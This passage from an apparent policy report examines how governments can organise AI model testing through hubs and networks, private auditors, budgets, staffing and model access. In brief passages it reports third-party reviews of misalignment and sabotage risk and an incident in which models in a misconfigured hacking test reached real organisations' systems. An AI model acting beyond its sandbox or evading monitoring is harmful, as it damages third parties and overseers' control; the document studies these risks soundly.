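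Overlap with existing regulators is harder to avoid. Lloyd's answer listed data protection, competition and equality law among the rules that already apply to AI in Britain. If a chatbot leaks medical records, the data protection regulator, the health regulator and a new AI agency could all open investigations, or each could wait for another to start. The human rights committee's single body would face this problem constantly because it would cover uses of AI throughout the economy, while a regulator for frontier models alone would face it less often. The EU has an AI Board, with a representative from every member state, to coordinate national authorities and share expertise. A government that sets up a new agency should at least specify in law which regulator leads when an incident falls under several, and require them to share their findings.

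## Coordinating a network of ministries, universities and outside evaluators

A country that already has good regulators, laboratories and universities may not need a new agency. It can leave the measuring to them and add a small central team, the hub, to coordinate it. This was the mixed option in the 2021 proposal. It is politically easy because no institution has to give anything up. The hub has to bring the institutions' findings together, because they can easily produce separate reports that give no overall answer.

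### What the hub does

Suppose a health minister wants to know whether AI agents are getting better at breaking into hospitals' computers. The hub would take the question through five steps:

1. It agrees the exact question with the officials who will use the answer, for example whether any freely downloadable model can take over a typical hospital network without human help.
2. It fixes the test method, including the tasks, the computing power each model gets and what counts as success.
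3. It allocates the work. A cybersecurity agency might build a simulated hospital, a university might run the models, and the health regulator might collect reports of real attacks.
4. It stores sensitive material, such as unreleased models and working attack methods, and decides which partners can see it.
5. It combines the results into one answer and tells the minister how confident to be in it.

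A hub also greatly reduces the amount of negotiation. If *n* teams all deal directly with one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, so eight teams need 28. If each deals only with a hub, they need eight. With 20 teams, the numbers are 190 and 20. This matters most for formal agreements, because two bodies that share secrets may need a contract and a security check for each link. Two university teams working on the same test should still be free to phone each other. But every link to the hub depends on one team, so a slow hub delays everybody.

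Fixing the method is probably the hardest of the five steps. The same model can get very different scores depending on its instructions, its software tools and the number of attempts it is allowed. Measurement laboratories have a standard way to find such discrepancies, which is to send every laboratory the same object and compare the answers. They express each laboratory's deviation as

z = (x − X) / σ

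where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the agreed reference value and *σ* is the spread that the organisers consider acceptable. By convention, a *z* above 3 or below −3 means that something is wrong.

A hub could do this with a released model. If the reference score on a set of hacking tasks is 60 percent and the acceptable spread is 4 points, a team that reports 74 percent has a *z* of 3.5. The hub should find out why before using any of that team's figures. In AI testing, though, the unusual result may be the most valuable one. The team may have allowed too many attempts or found a better way to bring out what the model can do, in which case the other seven teams have been underestimating the danger.

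### Four national networks

Canada's arrangement is close to the 2021 idea. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes an institute led by the industry and science ministry, with two separate research streams. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on priorities that the government sets, such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, runs the other stream with C$27 million of federal money, a little over half of the C$50 million that Canada set aside for AI safety. (The Canadian institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American one, but the two are unrelated.)

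CIFAR described its stream as "applied and investigator-led", so researchers have a large say in what they study. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten grants that year were for C$100,000 each and lasted one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme's co-directors said they wanted to build a community of safety researchers and would begin with known and emerging risks rather than the longer-term possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

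This is a sensible way to train people, but it isn't monitoring, because a one-year grant is too short for researchers to show a minister how something has changed over three years. The contribution's entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists, as one expected result, that research will give policymakers "AI Safety knowledge resources". Research could meet that description even if no official read it. The government-directed stream is better placed to answer ministers' questions because the ministry can tell the National Research Council what it needs to know.

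France linked existing bodies without creating a new legal entity. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed a French evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the metrology laboratory. In January 2025 the government put both into a wider network called INESIA, together with the national cybersecurity agency and a state unit that analyses digital platforms. Two offices steer INESIA, one that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister and one that promotes industry for the economy ministry. They are likely to disagree when a test reflects badly on a French company, so a third official needs the authority to decide.

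Japan has a central team in its Information-technology Promotion Agency, overseen by a council of more than ten ministries and agencies. Several national research institutes also take part. In September 2024 the team published early guides for companies on what to check when assessing an AI system and how to attack one to find its weaknesses. Shared guidance suits a council of this size because ministries can use it without agreeing on whether any particular model is dangerous.

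Singapore made an existing university centre its hub. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University was set up in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million, and the government later gave it the additional role of national AI safety institute. It works with the media and technology regulator. In late 2024 the regulator organised a contest in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers from four language models. Testers in California would probably have missed many of these biases, and a small country can do this kind of work without early access to any model.

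| | Canada | France | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Industry and science ministry | Two steering offices | Team in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Digital Trust Centre |
| Partners | National Research Council, CIFAR, universities | Inria, LNE, cybersecurity agency, platform analysis unit | Ministries and research institutes | Media and technology regulator, other researchers |
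| Who pays | Federal government | The state, mainly through the members' budgets | National government | National government |
| Who decides | The ministry for one stream, CIFAR and researchers for the other | The steering offices | The ministries' council | The centre and the government bodies that fund it |
| A product | 12 research projects funded in 2025 | A share of the 2025 joint tests of AI agents with other countries | Guides to assessing and attacking AI systems | A bias-testing contest across nine countries |

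None of the products in the last row is a repeated measurement. Partners can finish a grant, a guide or a contest and go back to their usual work. Running the same test every quarter requires a partner to commit staff time permanently, which a hub without its own money can't easily ask for.

### A network confined to government

The US has a network that includes no universities or companies. The Commerce Department launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, with the institute now known as CAISI as chair. The founding members were the defence department, including the National Security Agency; the energy department and ten of its national laboratories; the homeland security department, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests and assess models in fields such as nuclear security,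 biology and hacking.

Keeping such a network inside government makes sense because some of the test questions are secret. To find out whether a model understands how to build a nuclear weapon, someone has to write questions about building one and recognise a correct answer. Very few people outside the energy department's laboratories can lawfully do both. But outsiders can't check the work, and few of them will know whether the taskforce is active or dormant.

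The chair, CAISI, is also much weaker than the members. It can call a meeting, but it can't make the National Security Agency, which now leads the classified tests of hacking ability, spend a month on a test.

In October 2026 President Trump created another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times. The director of national intelligence chairs it. Its announced job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies and the public. The Force has the rank that CAISI lacks, but the testers work for CAISI and the taskforce's members. A country designing its own network should try to give the hub both high rank and testers, for example by having the head of the testing team also serve as secretary to the senior committee.

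### The international network

National institutes have their own network. Governments agreed to create it in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The Seoul agreement left each country to decide what its institute should do. Members have since run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in 2025, meant more to improve test methods than to rank models. The network can't allocate work as a national hub can, since no member has authority over another. It is still very useful to a small country, which can borrow test methods and compare its results on a released model with those of larger institutes. But the country can't count on getting their confidential results, because a developer that shows an unreleased model to one government hasn't agreed to show it to the rest.

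### What to keep inside and what to give out

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that government set the objectives and keep the core data and tools, while outsiders do much of the specialised work. The government has kept enough if, were a partner to leave, it could repeat the measurement next quarter with a different one without starting again.

By this test, the hub should keep these things inside:

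- the choice of questions and the final judgement;
- test questions that would lose their value if they leaked into training data;
- raw results, and the software needed to produce them again;
- agreements with developers.

The hub can ask outsiders to design new tests, run surveys, try to defeat safeguards, and do work that needs rare expertise, such as toxicology. Outsiders are also good at giving second opinions because they have less reason to defend the hub's earlier conclusions.

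For example, if CAISI holds the questions and marking scheme for the DualChem chemistry test, it can test next year's models without going back to Scale AI for every update.

Confidential material is another reason to keep some work in one place, because each partner that holds a copy is another target for thieves. Even METR, which publishes a policy on protecting confidential information, had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its public computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, according to its *Updates* page. A network of 20 university departments would probably do worse. The hub can reduce the risk by having partners use secure computers on its premises, so that sensitive files never leave the building.

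Outsourced tests can also go wrong without the client noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's set-up mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth only after it began assembling records for METR and noticed that its first search had missed some of them.

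That episode is evidence both for and against using outsiders. One partner's mistake affected several tests, so a hub should check a contractor's test environment itself before anyone runs a dangerous model in it. But while preparing evidence for a different outsider, the company found a problem that its own search had missed. Keeping all testing in-house wouldn't have guaranteed safety either, since AISI had an incident during its own testing.

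### Grants, contracts, secondments and public laboratories

How a hub pays for outside work largely determines how much control it keeps.

| | Who shapes the question | Who usually keeps the tools and data | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the researcher | The researcher's institution | New methods, training people | The hub can't insist on a particular result or date |
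| Contract | The hub | Whoever the contract names | Regular tests and surveys | The hub has to know exactly what it wants |
| Secondment | The hub | The hub | Scarce skills, secret work | The person leaves after a year or two |
| Public laboratory | The hub and the laboratory together | The laboratory, on the state's behalf | Work that lasts for decades | It can become slow and hard to replace |

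AISI has used grants widely. One early programme paid for research on protecting society from AI's effects, and a later one, the Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project on safety or security. Its largest effort, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. AISI publishes the problems it wants solved, and researchers propose ways to solve them. This gives government more say than a purely investigator-led scheme while leaving the methods to researchers, who understand them better.

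AISI has also persuaded others to fund research through the Alignment Project, which Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, describes as a coalition of governments, research organisations and philanthropists led by AISI. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Canada funds four of the projects at up to C$165,000 a year each. Canada thus joins a larger programme at low cost, and AISI spreads its research agenda with outside money. But Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, was among the coalition's early backers, as was Amazon's cloud business. The coalition therefore needs a written rule that donors have no say over which proposals win or what the researchers publish.

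Grants are a poor way to pay for monitoring because the hub can't require a grant recipient to repeat the same test each year. A contract can specify the date, the method and who owns the data. Contracts work well once a test is stable, but badly while researchers are still working out what to test, because every change has to be negotiated.

With a secondment, an expert from a university or company works for the hub temporarily. The expert uses the hub's data in its offices, so government keeps the data and whatever the expert builds. Kore and Dhawan mention variations such as joint university appointments, sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships. Someone who plans to return to an AI company shouldn't evaluate that company's models, which rules out many of the people who understand those models best.

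The two outside organisations that Whittlestone and Clark suggested for building up skills work differently. The UK's National Physical Laboratory is a state-owned company that maintains the country's measurement standards. MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies under long-term agreements. US rules have traditionally given such centres more access to sensitive government and commercial data than ordinary contractors get, and in return have limited their freedom to compete with private firms. This arrangement could suit AI testing well, because a laboratory that neither sells to AI companies nor competes with them is easier to trust with their secrets. Building such a laboratory takes years, so this route mostly helps countries that already have one.

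### Private auditors

Attendees at the workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarised suggested that an AI institute's jobs could include coordinating third parties. The number of third parties had grown by late 2026 because American companies had promised to hire them.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outsider assess the controls. A committee of each company's board is to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

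Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump described what he saw from the companies as "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no penalties, and its signatories left open who would choose the auditors and what standards the auditors would apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

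The draft Great American AI Act would go further by having CAISI license the auditors. Large developers would have to retain a licensed auditor, but Transformer found that they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would help ensure competence, since CAISI could refuse a licence to a firm with no real testers. It would do less to ensure independence if developers could still pick the licensed firm they expected to be most lenient.

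There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters how outside evaluators are chosen, paid and checked. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less afterwards.

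A government could copy this by charging developers a fee and having the hub assign an auditor from a licensed list. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could measure the same chimney again. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so the list would be short, and two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith. But the hub can at least stop developers from choosing their own auditors, and it can repeat a sample of the tests itself.

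Officials may also distrust the auditors for reasons unrelated to money. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that members of the Trump administration had regarded such groups with suspicion, and that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some evaluators had nonetheless met CAISI. A government that distrusts one group of evaluators should license several groups with different backers and compare their findings.

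### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is probably the best available guide to what an outside evaluator can find out. METR published several reviews of the company's risk reports, and its access varied widely.

METR's staff had very little access when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

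Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

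An outsider with one confidential document can check whether the argument supports the conclusion and whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one, but not whether the underlying data are right. The outsider also can't discover something the company never wrote down.

METR had already shown that this kind of reading is worthwhile. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. Separately, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version as an updated review had anticipated.

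METR learned much more in the autumn, when Anthropic let it analyse internal data for about 11 weeks and interview employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR needed the company's unpublished test scores to estimate the speed-up, so it could hardly have done so from a written report alone.

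Even then, Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Protecting trade secrets and not helping other developers to speed up are decent reasons to redact a public report, but much weaker reasons to withhold the evidence from a government hub that can keep it secret. A law on auditors should therefore require that the hub receive the full report.

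METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models and decide which evaluators to admit. Under a separate arrangement announced in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. It is also developing three tiers for evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, while those in the higher two do not and can publicly challenge any redaction. These terms are generous to METR, but Anthropic wrote them and can choose which evaluators to offer them to. Private evaluators can therefore provide a government with good evidence, but they are a poor substitute for its own testers.

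### How networks fail

The most common failure is probably that no one is responsible for the overall conclusion. Each partner reports on its own part, the hub compiles the reports, and the minister gets 200 pages with no answer to the original question. Experts who disagree can still reach a conclusion. METR's staff had doubts and disagreements about how much Anthropic had sped up, yet METR published a single estimate and was open about the uncertainty. A network can do the same if one named person in the hub has to sign a short answer to each question by a fixed date, with any dissent recorded underneath. Partners should be able to correct factual errors but not veto the answer.

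Partners also drift towards their own research interests, because universities promote people for new ideas and few journals will publish the fourth run of an old test. The hub should therefore buy routine measurements through contracts and use grants for exploration. It could also let a contractor spend perhaps a fifth of the money on its own questions, which would help keep good scientists interested in repetitive work.

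Results that can't be compared are harder to notice, because each one looks fine on its own. If one team lets a model try a task ten times and another lets it try once, the first will report a more capable model even though both tested the same one. Common software, such as AISI's free Inspect framework, helps, as does sending every team the same model once or twice a year. For comparisons between companies, a hub can give the whole job to a single evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though the four companies could still differ in what they chose to show METR.

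Experts' ties to AI companies are the most awkward problem, because excluding everyone who had worked for a developer, taken its grants or used its free models would rule out much of the field. A more workable rule would make every expert declare jobs, shares, grants and close personal connections. It would also bar anyone with a financial interest in a developer from tests of its models or its rivals' models, because a shareholder in one company gains from a bad result for another. The hub should publish the declarations, and its own staff should make the final judgement after selling any AI shares they hold.

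## Paying for staff, tests and computing

A team that tests AI models has five main costs, whether it belongs to a ministry, an agency or a network. These are technical salaries, computing and model use, comparison tests in which people attempt the same tasks as the models, secure facilities, and grants or contracts for outside researchers.

### What existing bodies spend

AISI has by far the largest budget of any government testing body. Mint reported that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025 and that it has about £66 million a year, so that money would last a little over three and a half years. The extra £120 million from October 2026, which The Straits Times also reported, is in addition to this. If AISI spends the extra money over four years, it will have about £96 million a year.

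CAISI gets far less. Congress gave it $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. In fiscal 2026, that was about half a percent of NIST's total funding of $1.85 billion, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for government computer upgrades. The fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* dates the investment to July 2024 and shows that NIST has committed about $6.2 million of it. Since February 2024, the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new award, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), so CAISI will probably have to make repayments from later budgets.

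Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million, according to the blog hey.paris. That total is less than AISI spends in one year, yet the institute's remit is very broad. Its job advertisements covered weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, influence on public information and wider risks to society.

| Body | Money | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About £66 million a year | About 200, over half of them technical | Money 2025, staff 2026 | Mint; Civil Service |
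| AISI, extra | £120 million | – | October 2026 | The Straits Times |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | At most about 65 | 2026 | Transformer |
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI Safety | Latest public count | Agence Europe |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million in total | – | November 2025 | hey.paris |

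The figure for CAISI's staff is an estimate, which follows from Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times as many people.

Reports put AISI's budget at about six or eight times CAISI's, depending on whether they count the loan. AISI's £66 million was worth about $89 million in October 2026, based on the conversion of £120 million to $161 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer added half the loan to CAISI's $10 million appropriation to get $15 million, which makes AISI's budget 5.9 times as large, or "almost six times". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* used only the appropriation and put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Since $89 million is 8.9 times $10 million, the Associated Press probably used a slightly lower British budget or an older exchange rate.

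### $20 million or $100 million

Congress funds a programme in two steps. One law authorises a maximum amount, and a separate appropriation supplies the money, which can be less. The bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, slightly more than AISI's £66 million.

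Accounts differ on why the bill kept the lower figure. The House Science Committee's record lists Obernolte's $100 million amendment as offered and then withdrawn. FedScoop reported that he withdrew it because he couldn't yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said that a House rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the bill could not exceed the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. The committee's record is better evidence of whether the amendment was offered, but the ceiling may well explain why Obernolte withdrew it.

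He also withdrew an amendment that would have let CAISI hire enough technical experts to do its job. The committee passed another amendment that would give CAISI the added task of tracking AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. It left open how to pay for most of the work the bill would add.

As of 5 December 2026, the government had no final appropriation for 2027. It was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending* (2026). The stopgap holds military construction funding largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). It probably does the same for CAISI, which would keep it at $10 million a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related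 Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI.

### What the testers earn

Most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) technical offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which are £74,605 and £70,395 at the top level. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base into a pension, or about £21,600 at that level. The allowance lets AISI keep base pay fairly close to civil service levels while paying scarce specialists nearly twice as much.

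These salaries have not kept up with the market, or even with inflation. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised posts at its fifth and sixth levels for £105,000 to £135,000, and the range is the same today.

In December 2025, NIST advertised a CAISI research scientist job paying $120,579 to $195,200. AISI's maximum salary of £145,000 is worth about $195,000, almost the same as CAISI's. AISI's much larger budget has paid for more people, computing and research grants rather than higher top salaries.

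Neither body can match the multimillion-dollar packages that some of AISI's staff turned down. A job at $2 million a year pays about ten times the maximum salary at either body. Raising government salaries by a fifth would barely narrow that gap, but it could help someone with a mortgage to accept the job, which is probably the right aim for a pay scale. Beyond that, a monitoring body has to attract people with the work itself. AISI's advertisements promise early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to ship a product.

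Hiring rules matter nearly as much as pay. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire quickly because it has exceptions to open competition. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can also hire people of nearly all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Security vetting limits what some of these recruits can do, since the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest requires ten. A newly arrived researcher may therefore be able to test a released chatbot but not work on a classified weapons-related test.

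CAISI can recruit under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency skip much of the usual process for ranking candidates. In one advertisement, NIST justified this by citing a severe shortage of candidates for the occupations concerned. But CAISI employs only US citizens, who must work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's careers page. The citizenship rule makes classified work easier and excludes many of the AI researchers already living in the US. CAISI can avoid some of these limits by taking people on as guest researchers, which NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists as an option alongside ordinary federal jobs.

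### Short stays and ties to companies

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". AISI has similarly used loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months. Short stays make a pay cut easier to accept because people can go back to a company afterwards.

Staff who stay only a year or two also cost more than they appear to. Suppose a body has 24 technical staff who each stay for two years, and a new arrival takes three months to become useful. The body has to replace 12 people a year, so it loses 12 × 3 = 36 months of work annually, equivalent to three full-time staff. If they each stay for only one year, it loses the equivalent of six. These figures exclude the time that experienced staff spend interviewing and training.

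Senior people leave too. AISI's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. CAISI has lost staff at several levels, and after its last director resigned, the head of NIST took on the job as well, according to the Associated Press. A monitoring body can limit the damage from departures by giving permanent contracts to the few people who maintain its regular tests and bringing in others for short stays to do new research.

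Short stays also create conflicts of interest. Someone who has worked at an AI company knows how it trains models and where the weaknesses are likely to be. Paul Christiano, who was head of AI safety at CAISI when Transformer wrote about it in July, had led work at OpenAI on aligning its models. But if the body keeps former employees away from their old company's models, and a third of those 24 technical staff came from one developer, only 16 could test that developer's next release.

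It is harder to deal with staff moving back to AI companies. A tester who hopes for a job at a company may soften a finding about it without quite noticing. The body can require staff to disclose job talks and to stop work on that company's models as soon as the talks begin. It could also make leavers wait three months before joining a developer they have tested, but it would usually have to pay them during that time, which comes to $50,000 for someone who costs $200,000 a year. A long waiting period would also put off good candidates, so it makes most sense for the people who saw the most sensitive material.

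### What one test costs

A test result is more useful to officials if they know how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR's time horizons depend on such comparisons, and measuring the human times directly requires paying people to do the tasks.

Take a test with 25 tasks that each require 27 hours, the longest that METR reported for public models in November 2026. Three people attempt each task, and the body pays them $100 an hour:

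25 tasks × 27 hours × 3 people × $100 = $202,500

The body spends this sum before it runs any models. The numbers of tasks and people and the hourly rate are illustrative, and a specialist in hacking or virology could easily charge more. The sum also leaves out the work of writing the tasks, finding the participants and marking their answers. Some participants will give up after two days, and the body still has to pay them.

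A monitoring body can't save money by reusing the same tasks forever. Once a model solves all 25 tasks, a much better model will get the same score, and the test can no longer measure progress. The replacements have to be harder, which usually means longer. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the same design will cost $405,000 after one doubling and about $2 million after a year. By then, each participant would need about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to complete a single task.

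No public budget will grow tenfold every year, so the body has to economise on people. One way is to change the mix of tasks and participants. Suppose it wants the average time for tasks of a certain kind. The uncertainty in that average, expressed as a variance, is roughly

τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

where *m* is the number of tasks, *n* is the number of people who attempt each one, τ² is how much the tasks differ and σ² is how much people differ on the same task. Having three people do 25 tasks costs the same in wages as having one person do each of 75 tasks. The second term is the same in both cases, because *mn* is 75, but the first term is only a third as large with 75 tasks. More tasks therefore give a better average for the same wages.

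Someone has to write the other 50 tasks, though. If only one person attempts each task, it is also hard to tell whether a very slow result means a difficult task, a weak participant or a mistake in the instructions. A sensible compromise is to have three people attempt each task in a small sample and one person attempt each of the rest.

The cheapest option is to ask experts to estimate how long tasks take, as AISI did when it estimated 20 hours for its 32-step simulated network attack. Such estimates are good enough to show that a task is long, but they are a much weaker basis for a trend because experts may misjudge hard tasks more than easy ones.

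Running the models is a separate expense. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt using the full 100 million tokens that AISI allowed Mythos Preview would cost $1,000, and ten attempts at each of 25 tasks would cost $250,000. The body would pay this again for every new model, while it pays human participants only once for each set of tasks. By the fourth model, it would have spent about five times as much on model use as on the participants.

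Companies sometimes cover this cost. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new biosecurity work, twice what the government is spending on the lab itself, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Credits are useful for large experiments, but a company can stop giving them, perhaps after a bad result. A monitoring body should be able to pay the ordinary price for its regular tests. It also needs to own or rent chips to run downloadable models, because relying on someone else's hosting can limit its tests, as AISI and CAISI found with Kimi K3.

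### A budget for 40 people

The budget below uses illustrative figures for a team whose main job is model testing. It is based on a yearly cost of $200,000 for each technical employee, including pension and payroll costs, and $125,000 for anyone else. The second column shows how the same team might manage on a quarter of the money.

| Annual cost | Full budget | Quarter budget |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | $4.8 million (24 people) | $1.6 million (8 people) |
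| Other staff | $2.0 million (16 people) | $0.5 million (4 people) |
| Model use | $3.0 million (12 models) | $0.75 million (3 models) |
| Chips for downloadable models | $1.0 million | $0.15 million |
| Human comparison tests | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Secure rooms and computers | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Grants and contracts | $2.0 million | None |
| Legal advice, travel, training and administration | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |
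| Total | $16.0 million | $4.0 million |

The full budget comes to $400,000 per person. AISI has £66 million for about 200 people, or about $440,000 per person, so the total is realistic for a body that works like AISI. The human testing line would pay for two sets of 25 tasks at $202,500 each, and the rest of that line would pay for writing and checking the tasks.

CAISI spends most of its money on salaries. The midpoint of its advertised salary range for a research scientist is about $158,000. At that rate, its $10 million appropriation would pay 63 people and leave nothing for pensions or computing. CAISI probably has close to that many staff, though not all of them are research scientists, so it must depend heavily on the loan or on other agencies' equipment.

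With a quarter of the money, the team should first narrow the range of risks it tests, because eight technical people can't test hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control well. They could run one good series of hacking tests on the three most important models each year, with one person per task for the human comparison. The team would drop all grants and most original research. It would borrow a secure room for a few weeks at a time, which would make it hard to examine an unreleased model at short notice.

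A director who keeps all four subjects and runs only a handful of tests in each, changing them whenever a specialist leaves, won't be able to show a minister whether anything is getting worse. A director might still prefer this approach, and it would please more ministries in the first year. Australia's institute faces this choice with its long list of risks, and it would probably do better to test for one or two of them and use other countries' published results for the rest.

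### Which costs a body can share

A host agency can provide payroll, lawyers, purchasing, offices and security vetting at little extra cost, and a team of 12 would use most of them only occasionally. A host that does secret work may also have secure rooms to lend. A team can share computing if the country has a suitable public machine. In Britain, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. A team would need an agreement giving it priority access so that it could test new models without waiting for a booking.

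A network is better at sharing the costs of designing tests. If five institutes use the same 25 tasks, each can pay a fifth of the $202,500, or $40,500, and get all the human results. They can also divide up the testing of released models and exchange scores, though this is harder with unreleased models. More copies of the tasks make a leak into training data more likely, so the institutes should keep a few tasks back.

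Neither arrangement removes the need for engineers who understand the newest models, and a team that shares resources also depends on another organization's budget. NIST lost more than 700 positions after President Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. Cuts like these can leave a hosted team with nobody to approve a contract or repair a server, even if its own budget is intact.

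## Getting access to models and company data

Even a well-funded team can learn little if a company won't give it access to the right model. Access ranges from a chatbot subscription to months with a developer's internal files, and a government should work out which kind it needs to answer its questions before it starts negotiating. Deeper access is harder to get, and it is easy to lose, as AISI found in September 2026.

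### Four levels of access

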